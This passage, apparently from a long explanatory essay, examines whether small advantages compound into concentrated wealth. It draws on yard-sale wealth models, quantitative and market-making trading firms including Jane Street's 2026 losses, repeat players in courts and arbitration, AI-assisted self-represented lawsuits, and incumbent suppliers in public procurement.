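|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic yard-sale model | Nobody | Decides the winner | None | None | One person owns everything |
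| With advantage and tax | The richer person in each trade | Decides who gets rich first | Flat wealth tax | None | An oligarch owns 1 − τ/ζ, or there is no oligarch |
| Basic model on a network | Nobody | Decides the local winners | None | None | Many people are locally rich |
| Market selection | The most accurate trader | Averages out over time | None | None | The most accurate trader owns everything |
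| Bouchaud and Farmer | Nobody for long | Decides who is rich at any time | None, but wealth resets at death | Constant | Wealth is very unequal, but nobody owns everything |

Market selection is the only one of these models in which better decisions determine who wins. Concentrated wealth is therefore poor evidence that the richest people make better decisions than others.

### How far the models apply

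Polk and Boghosian report that a version of the yard-sale model that allows for debt matches the distribution of American household wealth from 1989 to 2016, with an average error of at most 0.16 percent. They also fitted it to 14 European countries and found all of them near the critical point. This impressive fit doesn't establish why wealth is distributed that way, since Bouchaud and Farmer also get realistic inequality without a wealth-attained advantage or a tax.

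The yard-sale model leaves out the value that trade creates. Suppose a seller values an old bicycle at $40 and a buyer values it at $100. If $70 is the fair price and the buyer pays $80, the model counts only her $10 mistake, even though she is $20 better off than before. A poor person could get less than half the gain from every trade and still grow richer each year. Boghosian and his co-authors accept that the model must include production and consumption before anyone can use it for policy.

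Growth would not prevent concentration if everyone's wealth grew at the same rate. Wages can help more. If everyone earned the same amount and saved it, wages worth 5 percent of average wealth a year would change people's shares exactly as a 5 percent flat tax does. Real wages are unequal, though, and poor people spend most of theirs. Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel expect wealth creation to keep the economy from freezing, but they also expect trade to move the new wealth toward the rich.

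People can also refuse to trade. Nobody who understood the arithmetic would keep staking a fifth of her wealth on a fair coin toss against someone richer. The model assumes that people don't notice their mistakes. This is plausible when the mistakes are small, but small mistakes concentrate wealth slowly. Housing and medical care are harder to refuse, so a landlord or a hospital may have an advantage that a bicycle seller lacks.

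People keep betting in financial markets if they think they know better than everyone else. Bouchaud and Farmer's traders all believe that the market is wrong, and the more they disagree with it, the more profit they expect. But Bob, a trader in Blume and Easley's example, can protect his share of total wealth by adopting the market price as his own belief. He then buys the two tickets in proportion to their prices, so his share stays the same whichever event happens. Ann can then take wealth only from people who keep betting against the market.

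## What has happened to the most reliable edges in financial trading?

Financial trading offers the best conditions for a decision edge to compound. Traders make thousands of similar decisions a day, soon learn from prices which ones were right, and can put the profits into larger positions. A few firms have beaten their rivals this way for decades. Their owners have become extremely rich, but the firms still trade in markets they don't control.

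### Medallion and Virtu

The Medallion fund belongs to Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm that the mathematician and former codebreaker Jim Simons founded in 1982. The firm's computers search past prices for weak patterns and trade on them, usually holding each position for days or weeks. *The Man Who Solved the Market* (Zuckerman, 2019) reports that the fund earned an average of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39 percent after fees. Its trading profits came to more than $100 billion.

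Zuckerman also reports that Robert Mercer, who later helped run the firm, told a friend that it was right on 50.75 percent of its trades. The remark was casual and left out the size of the gains and losses. If every trade were an even-money bet, the edge would be only 1.5 percent of the stake, smaller than the 51 percent coin's. At the best stake, a player with this edge would need about 4,400 independent bets a year, or 17 per trading day, to match Medallion's return before fees. According to Zuckerman, the fund made 150,000 to 300,000 trades a day, but many were pieces of larger orders and others presumably shared a cause, so it made far fewer independent bets.

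Cornell (2020) calculates in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* that $100 growing at the fund's rate before fees would have become $398.7 million between 1988 and 2018. At that rate, $100 million would have become about $400 trillion, close to the wealth of all the world's households.

Nothing like that happened, because Renaissance pays out the fund's profits and limits its size, in recent years to around $10 billion. It stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993 and later returned the remaining outsiders' money, so the fund now trades mainly for the firm's own people. A fund that makes 66 percent on a constant $10 billion earns $6.6 billion every year, which is a huge sum but an additive payoff rather than a compounding one.

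The limit makes sense because an edge this thin disappears when too much money is traded on it. If a share typically moves by $1 between purchase and sale, a trader who is right 50.75 percent of the time makes an average of 1.5 cents per share. She loses all of that profit if her own buying raises the price by 2 cents.

Renaissance also runs larger, slower-trading funds for outsiders. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76 percent while the firm's institutional equities fund lost about a fifth. One bad year doesn't prove much, and the funds use different strategies. Still, the firm with perhaps the best record in investing has not found a way to earn Medallion's returns on much more money.

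Virtu Financial's record is even steadier. When it applied to list its shares in 2014, it disclosed that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days from 2009 to 2013. Virtu is a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell the same thing at slightly different prices. If it buys a share at $9.99 and sells it at $10.01, it earns 2 cents without having to predict where the price will go.

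A record like this doesn't require much skill per trade. If daily profits follow a bell curve, one losing day in 1,238 means the average daily profit is about 3.15 times the standard deviation. The 51 percent coin would produce the same record with about 25,000 independent tosses a day. Virtu traded more than 10,000 securities and other instruments around the world, which helped it spread its bets.

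But Virtu was a small company. It earned $182 million in 2013, while JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, earned $17.9 billion. Virtu could not have earned a hundred times as much by putting in a hundred times as much money, because a market maker can trade only as much as other people want to buy and sell at its prices, and it shares that business with other market makers.

### Races that the fastest firms win

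A market maker loses money when it is slow to change its prices. Suppose an index of American shares rises on the futures market in Chicago. A fund in New York that tracks the same index is now worth more, but for an instant market makers are still offering it at the old price. They rush to withdraw their offers, and other traders rush to accept them first.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured this opportunity from 2005 to 2011. Its typical duration fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the typical profit per opportunity hardly changed. They estimate the total profit at about $75 million a year. Meanwhile, one company spent about $300 million on a new cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. A trader still using 2005 equipment in 2011 would have lost nearly every race, so firms had to keep spending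 to stay competitive.

A trading firm's speed relative to its rivals matters more than its absolute speed. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2019) examines trading in large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. A few firms earned a disproportionate share of the revenue, and competition did not even out the differences between firms over those five years. When the exchange offered a faster connection to its computers, firms that moved up the speed ranking also earned more.

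Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) studied the races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including the failed attempts that ordinary market data leave out. In a typical large stock, a race took place about once a minute and lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about a fifth of all trading. Six firms had more than 80 percent of the wins and more than 80 percent of the losses, so the fastest firms regularly lost to one another.

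These studies are the best evidence from trading that a small edge can keep a market concentrated among a few firms. An outsider can't copy a speed advantage just by learning about it, because the fastest firms are also buying better equipment. But the profits from such races are limited. The London study estimates them at about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Even a firm that won every race could not use the extra money to make prices go out of date more often.

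### Why a trading edge shrinks

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) explains how a fund manager can remain skilled while the fund's investors earn nothing extra. The manager finds profitable trades, but each additional dollar goes into a worse trade or moves prices further against the fund. Investors don't know which managers are skilled, so they move money into funds with high past returns until they expect to earn no more after fees than they would in an index fund.

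In a simplified version, a manager with a very small fund can beat the market by 6 percentage points a year, but that advantage shrinks by 1 percentage point for every $1 billion invested.

| Size of fund | Extra return | Extra profit per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | $50 million |
| $3 billion | 3% | $90 million |
| $4 billion | 2% | $80 million |
| $6 billion | 0% | $0 |

The best size for the fund is $3 billion. If the manager charges a fee of 3 percent, investors will bring in exactly that much, the manager will collect $90 million a year, and investors will do no better than the market. If the manager owns all the money, she earns the same $90 million but should pay it out each year, since reinvesting it would make the fund too large. A manager with twice the skill earns four times as much, $360 million a year, but her fund still has a best size, $6 billion.

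A successful fund can therefore become ordinary through growth alone, as well as through luck running out or rivals catching up.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, estimated how much of the decline in trading edges comes from luck in the original data and how much from other traders copying them. They took 97 characteristics that academic studies had linked to higher or lower stock returns, such as a recent rise in price, and tested each one in three periods. During the years covered by the original studies, an investor who bought the favored stocks and bet against the others earned an average of 0.58 percent a month. After those years but before publication, the return was 26 percent lower. Most other traders had not yet read the study, so luck could explain at most about this much of the decline. After publication, the return was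 58 percent lower than in the original period.

The further drop is a rough measure of how much imitation reduces returns. The average pattern still earned about 0.24 percent a month after publication, before trading costs. The patterns lasted longer in stocks that were costly or risky to trade, where imitators had less to gain.

Imitation also depends on which markets investors study. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the Globe*, examined 241 such patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable drop in returns after publication only in the United States. A published method can keep working for years in a market with few well-funded traders, but investors can usually put less money into such a market.

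Traders can lose an edge without anyone publishing it. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) tested a simple strategy of buying the previous day's losing stocks and betting against its winners. Before trading costs, the strategy would have earned an average of 1.38 percent a day in 1995 and 0.13 percent in 2007. To earn the old return on its own capital, a fund would have had to borrow enough to hold positions more than ten times as large.

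In August 2007 at least one large fund seems to have sold its positions quickly. The sales caused losses at many other funds that held the same stocks, and they had to sell too. The simple strategy lost almost 7 percent in three days and regained most of it on the fourth. Funds had been borrowing to make up for edge decay, which had reduced the profit on each trade, but the borrowing also made the trades riskier. For a fund that had borrowed heavily, the recovery came too late.

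### Trading with language models

Large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, gave traders a new way to read the news. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave models headlines about companies and asked whether each was good or bad news for the share price. They used headlines published after the models' training data ended, so that data could not have included what happened next. They then calculated the returns from buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news.

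The answers predicted the next day's price movements, especially for small companies and bad news. Older and smaller models did worse. But the strategy weakened. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides the extra return by its variability, fell from about 6.5 at the end of 2021 to 3.7 in 2022, 2.3 in 2023 and 1.2 in the first months of 2024.

Lopez-Lira and Tang link the fall to the spread of language models among traders, which would make prices react to news faster. That is plausible for 2023 and 2024. However, OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, so its popularity can't explain the drop from 6.5 to 3.7. The first figure is also based on only one quarter. Some of the decline may have come from mean reversion, or from firms that already had their own language models.

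An investor could not have earned these returns on a large sum either. Small companies' shares are expensive to trade, and a strategy that changes its holdings every day incurs those costs daily.

Funds can use language models for more than reading headlines. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) estimated which funds relied on them. They had ChatGPT extract information from companies' calls with investors, then checked how closely each fund's trades followed it. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions, followed it much more closely after ChatGPT's release. Those that did earned 2 to 4 percentage points more a year than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk.

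The gains went mainly to hedge funds that employed AI specialists. Other investment companies, such as mutual fund managers, had access to the same chatbot but did not clearly benefit. So cheap access to a model doesn't automatically even out returns, because a fund also needs people who know what to ask and how to trade on the answer. This evidence covers only the first couple of years after ChatGPT's release. AI use was also inferred from trades, so a fund that became better at analyzing companies might look like one that had adopted AI.

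If the advantage lasted, a gap of 3 percentage points would double an adopter's size relative to other funds in about 23 years. The results on headlines suggest it would be hard to keep a gap open that long with a tool anyone can rent. The largest trading firms are trying to build something harder to copy. McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* describes how they buy chips in large numbers to train their own language models and build trading models. Rivals can't rent those models, though they can hire the people who made them.

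### Record revenue in 2025 and 2026

Jane Street, a New York firm that trades with its own money, took in $39.6 billion from trading in 2025. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) calls this a Wall Street record, 11 percent more than JPMorgan made from trading. Jane Street had 3,500 employees, so it took in about $11 million per employee. It set the record even though India's securities regulator temporarily banned it from the country's markets that year.

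Jane Street had already passed that total by mid-August 2026. Its trading revenue for the year to date was more than $40 billion, according to a source quoted in a Reuters report, *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026). Reuters counts from January, as does a Bloomberg report, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). PPC Land's *Jane Street loses $15bn as leveraged AI bets collapse in July* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, gives the same figure "for the year to Friday", which on its own could also mean the previous twelve months.

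Two other market makers set records. Citadel Securities made $12.2 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $15 billion, according to a November 2026 news flash on the Chinese site Eastmoney. Hudson River Trading made about $12.3 billion in 2025, according to Sen's sources, and more than $21 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Davies in *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026* (2026).

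| Firm | Trading revenue in 2025 | Trading revenue in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | Over $40 billion by mid-August |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | $15 billion by the end of September |
| Hudson River Trading | About $12.3 billion | Over $21 billion by the end of September |

These firms and others like them are taking business from banks. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) reports an estimate that trading firms outside banking made $114 billion in 2025, 45 percent more than in 2024. Banks made $260.7 billion by Hedgeweek's account, but their revenue grew by only 13 percent. The trading firms' share of the combined total rose from about 25 to 30 percent in a year. If both groups kept growing at these rates, that share would reach half in a little over three years.

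It probably won't stay the same, because 2025 and 2026 were unusually good years for market makers. Davies attributes their success in 2026 to "the right kind of volatility", in which prices go up and down a lot without moving far in either direction. Market makers then buy from nervous sellers and sell back to them when they change their minds. When prices keep moving one way, a market maker tends to be left holding what everyone else is selling.

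The gains were also widespread. Hedgeweek's *London quant fund Quadrature generates $8.7bn in trading profits* describes a much less famous firm that made more from trading in a year than most banks do. Such results are evidence against one firm pulling away from all the others. But many quantitative hedge funds did very badly in 2026, even though they hire the same kinds of mathematicians and computer scientists. This suggests that talent and computers were not enough, and that being a market maker seems to have mattered at least as much.

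Still, market makers can reinvest in a way that Medallion doesn't. Hedgeweek's *Jane Street outpaces rivals with record $40bn trading haul* notes that Jane Street has no outside investors, so its profits can stay in the firm and support larger positions. But its best trades may not be able to absorb the extra money. Hudson River had roughly $20 billion in trading capital, according to Hedgeweek, and took in more than that in nine months. A firm in this position soon has more cash than it can use to quote prices, and its owners must withdraw the rest or find another use for it.

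### How Jane Street lost $15 billion in a month

Besides making markets, Jane Street holds positions for weeks or months, as a hedge fund does, and owns stakes in private companies, including the AI developer Anthropic. It also invested in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, became known for a 2024 essay, also called "Situational Awareness," which predicted that AI would reach human-level ability within a few years.

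The fund put most of its money into companies that stood to gain from AI, and it borrowed to buy more. It returned 439 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a report that year by Li Dan for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, based on the *Financial Times* and CNBC. AI stocks fell sharply in July, and Hedgeweek reported that the fund lost 67 percent that month.

Borrowing explains how a fund can lose so much so quickly. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own, borrows $200 million and buys $300 million of shares. If the shares fall by 20 percent, they are worth $240 million. The fund still owes $200 million, so it has $40 million left and has lost 60 percent of its own money.

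Its lenders now demand more security, which is known as a margin call. If they insist that the fund's own money cover at least a third of its holdings, it can keep only $120 million of shares and must sell the other half at once. The sale may push prices down further, and potential buyers know that the fund can't wait. Its managers may be right about where the shares will be in five years, but the fund will no longer own the ones it sold. The fund has the same problem as someone who bets too much on the favorable coin, except that its lenders can also force it to stop early.

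Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in roughly a decade. Sen initially attributed the whole loss to the fund Situational Awareness, but later accounts attribute only part of it to the fund. The jobs site eFinancialCareers, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says Jane Street had invested $2.5 billion in the fund, the stake had grown to $10 billion, and up to $7 billion of the July loss came from it. This is consistent with a 67 percent fall in a $10 billion stake, which would be a loss of $6.7 billion. Doherty and colleagues report that Jane Street's bets on Asian stock markets also lost money.

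Jane Street described its stake as flat on the year, but a fund that gains 439 percent and then loses 67 percent is still up about 78 percent. Fees, later additions to the investment or different dates could explain the difference.

Market making was not the problem. Turner Batty, a Jane Street partner, told employees that the firm's short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever". A market maker that buys and sells the same share all day makes thousands of small bets, and a fall in the share price hurts it only while it holds some. An investor who buys fifty AI stocks and keeps them is betting that they will rise, and if they rise and fall together, the fifty positions are close to a single large bet.

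The distinction also changes how to read the firm's record revenue. Jane Street made $16.1 billion in the first quarter, and its total of more than $40 billion already includes the July loss. It must therefore have made about $39 billion from April to June and in early August, roughly twice as much per month as in the first quarter. In a later Wallstreetcn article, Li quotes an internal memo in which the firm said it had lost money largely on the same trades that had done so well in the second quarter. Some of the record revenue therefore probably came from a bet on the direction of stock prices that later lost money. How much is unclear, because Jane Street doesn't publish separate figures.

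Hudson River had $11.4 billion in revenue in the second quarter and did not expect losses like Jane Street's, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. So a large market maker could avoid such a loss in July 2026. Jane Street had chosen to carry risks that Hudson River apparently had not.

Jane Street could also afford the losses, which would have destroyed most trading firms. They cost it a few months' revenue, in part because its steadier business kept earning money. The firm closed many of the losing positions and reduced its risk elsewhere. In August, large investors such as Fidelity still bought its new bonds in a $14.6 billion sale.

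### Who profited from the sale

Citadel, Griffin's hedge fund company, which is separate from Citadel Securities, bought most of the public shares that Situational Awareness held. According to Li's first report, the sale was worth about $16 billion and the two sides agreed on it within 24 hours. Aschenbrenner's fund survived and kept its private investments, including about $5 billion of shares in Anthropic.

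Citadel bought the portfolio at a discount, and AI stocks then recovered. By late August, Citadel had resold 80 percent of the portfolio at a large profit, according to *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio gathering huge profits* (Knab, 2026). Citadel's equities fund gained about 14 percent in July, which Li attributes partly to this purchase.

To make this profit, Citadel needed enough cash to buy $16 billion of shares within a day and staff who could value them overnight. Very few firms have both. Citadel did not need a better forecast of AI's future than Aschenbrenner's. Other large funds, including Millennium, also bid, which presumably limited the discount, but a small fund with excellent judgment could not have taken part.

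Financial power can become more concentrated in this way even if no firm steadily grows faster than the others. Small and medium-sized funds take large risks, some fail, and the few firms with cash to spare buy the failed funds' holdings cheaply. Citadel had done this before. In 2006 it and JPMorgan took over the energy trades of Amaranth, a hedge fund that had lost about $6 billion on natural gas, and in 2007 it bought the credit portfolio of Sowood, another failing fund.

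The advantage goes only to firms that still have cash when others run out. In 2008, the year after the Sowood purchase, Citadel's own main funds lost about 55 percent, and it had to stop investors from withdrawing money.

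## Do parties that litigate often win more, and does winning build on itself?

Traders lose an edge when rivals copy it. An insurance company that defends thousands of injury claims is less vulnerable to copying, because most people who sue it will never bring another claim and so cannot use what they learn. The American legal scholar Marc Galanter called such a company a repeat player and its opponents one-shotters in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He argued that repeat players do better even when the law is neutral, and that they can shape the rules for later cases.

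### Where the advantage comes from

Part of the advantage is expertise. A repeat player employs specialists, reuses its arguments and often wrote the contract in dispute. It also gets to know the court. Galanter quotes an account of a clerk who grouped big creditors' cases together, which saved the creditors trips, and who tended to believe them over debtors he had never met.

A repeat player can also focus on its average result across many cases. Suppose an injured driver has an even chance of winning $100,000 in court. The claim is worth $50,000 on average, but a driver with medical bills may accept $35,000 rather than risk getting nothing. The insurer has thousands of claims, so any one trial hardly matters to it. If it settles 1,000 claims on these terms, it can expect to save $15 million compared with going to trial.

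A party that litigates often can even influence which cases a court decides. Galanter's example comes from Stewart Macaulay's research on a law that let car dealers sue manufacturers for acting in bad faith. Manufacturers could settle when the facts favored the dealer and fight when they didn't. A dealer with one franchise to lose cares more about the money than about the precedent. A manufacturer, however, might spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000. If the ruling saves $3,000 in each of the next 20 cases, the manufacturer comes out $30,000 ahead.

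Galanter offered this as conjecture and noted exceptions. A homeless alcoholic whom the police keep arresting knows the courts well but gains little from it. An insurance manager may take a large claim to trial because settling it would endanger his career. A one-shotter can fight as hard as she likes because she will never have to deal with the company again.

### Extra wins and easier wins

Suppose an insurer tries 1,000 cases a year and wins 55 percent of them instead of 50. If each win saves it $20,000, it gains an extra $1 million a year. This payoff is additive, because winning this year's cases doesn't make next year's easier. If a favorable precedent then raises the win rate to 60 percent, the yearly gain doubles to $2 million but doesn't keep growing. The advantage compounds only if each favorable ruling makes the next one more likely, and even then its growth must slow as the win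 rate approaches 100 percent.

Galanter notes that only a small fraction of litigation involves disagreement about what the rules are, so most victories set no precedent. A precedent that helps one insurer against claimants usually helps every other insurer too. It moves money from claimants to the industry without helping any insurer grow faster than its rivals.

### The record in appeal courts

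Appeal courts uphold most of the decisions they review, so a party that mostly defends earlier victories will win often, whatever its skill. In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987) adjusted for this by calculating a net advantage, which is the share of its own appeals that a type of party won minus the share its opponents won when they appealed.

Their sample contained 5,904 cases from the supreme courts of 16 US states between 1870 and 1970. Stronger parties won 42.0 percent of their appeals against weaker ones, and weaker parties won 36.8 percent of theirs, a net advantage of about 5 percentage points. This advantage was larger in some relationships that closely fit Galanter's theory. Landlords won 51 percent of their appeals against tenants, while tenants won 32 percent of theirs, though each figure comes from only 47 appeals.

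The advantage did not grow in disputes between private parties. It was 6.3 points in 1870–1900, 6.2 in 1905–35 and 1.8 in 1940–70. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each period, the drop could easily be due to chance. But doubling each period would have raised the advantage to about 25 points, which is far outside the margin of error.

Governments did improve, winning 49 percent of their civil cases in the first period, 64 percent in the second and 67 percent in the third. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that this was because governments became more professional. Most of the gain came between the first and second periods, which looks more like the effect of a reform than like compounding.

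Songer, Sheehan and Haire's *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* applied the same measure to the federal courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988 and found much larger gaps.

| Net advantage in percentage points | 1925–36 | 1937–45 | 1946–60 | 1961–69 | 1970–88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | −11.7 | −5.1 | −12.9 | −7.1 | −17.0 |
| Businesses | +0.4 | −6.1 | −0.6 | −4.0 | −3.6 |
| State and local governments | +12.9 | +19.6 | +23.5 | +14.9 | +14.2 |
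| Federal government | +21.8 | +15.4 | +15.6 | +30.6 | +33.6 |

Businesses' results did not improve over 64 years. The federal government's advantage roughly doubled after 1960, which is the closest these figures come to showing compounding. Criminal appeals may explain part of it, because convicted defendants often appeal even when their case is weak. The government's net advantage over individuals was 43 points in criminal cases and 27 in civil ones.

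Party strength still mattered after Songer and colleagues controlled for criminal cases and the judges' politics. Each step up from individual to business to state government to federal government raised an appellant's odds of winning by 39 percent. Some of this advantage comes from better lawyers, whom a rich party that rarely litigates could also hire. *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, by Szmer, Songer and colleagues, finds that parties that litigate often hire better lawyers, and that those lawyers independently add to their clients' success.

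### Why win rates can mislead

Courts decide only the disputes that nobody has settled or dropped. Suppose a company faces 1,000 claims. It pays 300 because they are clearly strong, and 600 claimants give up because their claims are clearly weak. The other 100 are close, so the company wins about half of them in court. It then gets a precedent in its favor. More claimants now give up, but the cases that reach a judge are still the close ones, so the company still wins about half. It pays out less than before even though its win rate hasn't changed.

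Wheeler and colleagues connect this argument with a 1984 paper by George Priest and Benjamin Klein. It means that flat win rates can't rule out compounding. Selection can also exaggerate an advantage. If the company settles every claim it expects to lose, it may win 90 percent of its trials while paying most of the people who make claims against it. A proper test would include settlements and claims that people never brought, but companies often keep settlement terms secret.

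### When the repeat player helps choose the judge

Many employers and banks require workers or customers to have disputes decided by a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitrators who want more work have a reason to please the employer or bank, because it will have more disputes to arbitrate.

*An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) examined 3,945 cases handled by the American Arbitration Association. Employees won 21.4 percent of the 1,213 cases that ended in an award. They won less often, and received less money, against employers with several cases, possibly because large employers have better lawyers and personnel departments. Employees also did worse when the same arbitrator had more than one case with the same employer, which is harder to explain by size alone.

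*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) uses about 9,000 disputes to study how brokerage firms and their customers choose arbitrators. Both sides receive the same randomly generated list of arbitrators and can strike out names. Arbitrators with an industry-friendly record were 40 percent more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones. Because the list is random, this is convincing evidence that firms use knowledge of arbitrators' records that most customers lack. In the paper's model, arbitrators compete to be acceptable to firms, so all of them lean toward the industry.

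This is better evidence of a self-reinforcing advantage than anything in the appeal-court data, because the firms' choices affect who decides later cases. Contract terms can work in a similar way. In 2011 the US Supreme Court let AT&T enforce a contract that required customers to arbitrate individually, in a dispute over about $30 of sales tax on a phone. Other companies could then use similar wording to prevent customers from suing together. But the whole industry benefits from such a ruling, as it does from a precedent, so neither example shows one firm gaining a growing lead over its competitors.

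### What evens the odds

A class action combines thousands of small claims into a case large enough to pay for good lawyers, which is why banning class actions matters. Contingency fees let people sue without money, because the lawyer takes a share of any winnings and nothing if the case is lost. A lawyer who handles only injury claims also becomes a repeat player. But she can spend only limited time on each case, while a manufacturer can spend more than the case is worth because it expects similar cases.

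Better representation, including legal aid, may close much of the gap. In Wheeler and colleagues' private cases between moderately unequal parties, weaker parties won 48 percent of their appeals when they had a law firm and their opponent had a lawyer working alone, but 29 percent when the opponent had the firm. Firms may have picked the better cases, so the lawyers' own effect is probably smaller than this 19-percentage-point difference.

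Judges sometimes favor the weaker side. Federal judges must give a charitable reading to filings from people without lawyers. In the federal appeal courts of the 1960s, individuals had a net advantage of 6 points over businesses. Songer and colleagues also cite research on the Philippine Supreme Court, where individuals did better than both businesses and the government. In *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts*, Brace and Hall examined all 6,750 cases that those courts decided in 1996 and found that a court's circumstances strongly affected how it treated the weaker side. A repeat player's advantage therefore depends partly on the judges, and new appointments can reduce or reverse it.

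### AI brings more people to court

Americans have filed far more lawsuits without a lawyer since ChatGPT's release. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that, excluding prisoners' cases, the share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party rose from about 11 percent to 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. Nearly all the increase came from plaintiffs. An AI-text detector flagged 18 percent of a sample of complaints from early 2026, compared with almost none before 2023.

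Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners' petitions in the same districts as a comparison group. Self-representation rose 6.6 points more in other cases than in these petitions, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for the earlier trend. AI is a likely cause, since something that affected all litigants equally would not have produced this difference.

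The new plaintiffs rarely win in court. In Shah and Levy's data, self-represented parties clearly won less than 1 percent of the cases that ended within 180 days, as before. But settlements in these cases rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. The share of cases that settled hardly changed, so the new plaintiffs seem to get settlements about as often as earlier plaintiffs did. The data don't show how much money they received.

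*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked for signs of AI in the wording of complaints. First-time plaintiffs filed 79 percent of the complaints that looked AI-written and 70 percent of the others. The AI-style complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61 percent of them, compared with 54 percent of the rest. AI may have encouraged people with weaker claims to sue, so the higher dismissal rate doesn't mean AI makes a given complaint worse.

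Even a suit that fails costs the defendant money. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm's finding that employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49 percent in a year. Each case also involves more paperwork. By mid-2025, docket entries in the first six months were 38 percent above their earlier average in self-represented cases and 23 percent above it in cases with lawyers.

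AI has not yet made the best lawyers cheaper for large companies. Zhang and colleagues, who work for an AI company, report that the largest American law firms' revenue grew 13 percent in 2025 while their billable hours stayed almost flat. In an October 2026 test, the best AI model fully completed only about a quarter of the complex legal tasks. None of these studies measures whether companies that use AI win more often.

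The clearest gains from AI so far have gone to people without lawyers, who can file more suits and obtain more settlements. AI gives them a cheap substitute for some of a repeat player's expertise, but it does not let them write the contract or wait for a better test case. Before deciding which cases to settle, a company can also use AI to search each judge's past rulings, where the law allows, and thousands of its own old claims, which a first-time plaintiff does not have.

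## How much do better negotiators and better AI agents gain in buying and selling?

A company that supplies a government year after year is also a repeat player. It knows how officials judge bids and what went wrong last time, and it often wins again when its contract comes up for renewal. A supplier can keep winning without being any better than its rivals, though, so repeated wins are not enough to show that an advantage is compounding.

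### Suppliers who already have the contract

Suppose a city hires a company to clean its schools. After five years the company knows how long each building takes, so it may be able to do the work for less than a newcomer. Replacing it would also mean handing out new keys, repeating the security checks and putting up with some dirty classrooms while the new cleaners learned the job. And the official in charge may like the company's manager. Of these advantages, only the lower costs would matter to a city choosing a cleaner for the first time.

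If switching would cost the city $80,000, the company can charge up to $80,000 more than its cheapest rival and still be the better deal. The extra $80,000 is 8 percent of a $1 million contract, but it doesn't grow at the next renewal. To make the gain compound, the company would have to use the money to win contracts in other cities, where another company is already the incumbent.

Greenstein (1993), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?*, looked for this kind of advantage in US agencies' purchases of mainframe computers. Agencies tended to buy from the company whose machines they already had, even after he allowed for other reasons why an agency and a company might suit each other. They also avoided the switching cost of buying systems that were incompatible with their old ones.

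Favoritism is harder to detect. *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) compared Italian towns whose mayor had narrowly won another term with towns whose mayor had narrowly lost. Towns that kept their mayor attracted fewer bidders, paid more, and were more likely to hire the same firm again. Luck largely decides such close elections, so better suppliers in those towns probably don't explain the difference.

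But repeated wins aren't always a bad sign. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compares Italian public works contracts above and below the value at which the law required an open auction. Below it, officials had more freedom to choose whom to invite. The same firms won these smaller contracts more often, yet the results were no worse and may have been better.

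Winning a road-building contract can make a firm less likely to win the next one. Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer (2003), in *Estimation of a Dynamic Auction Game*, found that California highway contractors with unfinished work were less likely to win further contracts because that work raised their costs. A contractor can eventually buy more machines, but until then a rival with idle crews has the advantage.

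### Software that negotiates with suppliers

Large buyers negotiate repeatedly too, but they don't have time to negotiate with every supplier. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and many of them used to get standard terms without negotiation. In 2021 it tried a negotiation chatbot from a company called Pactum.

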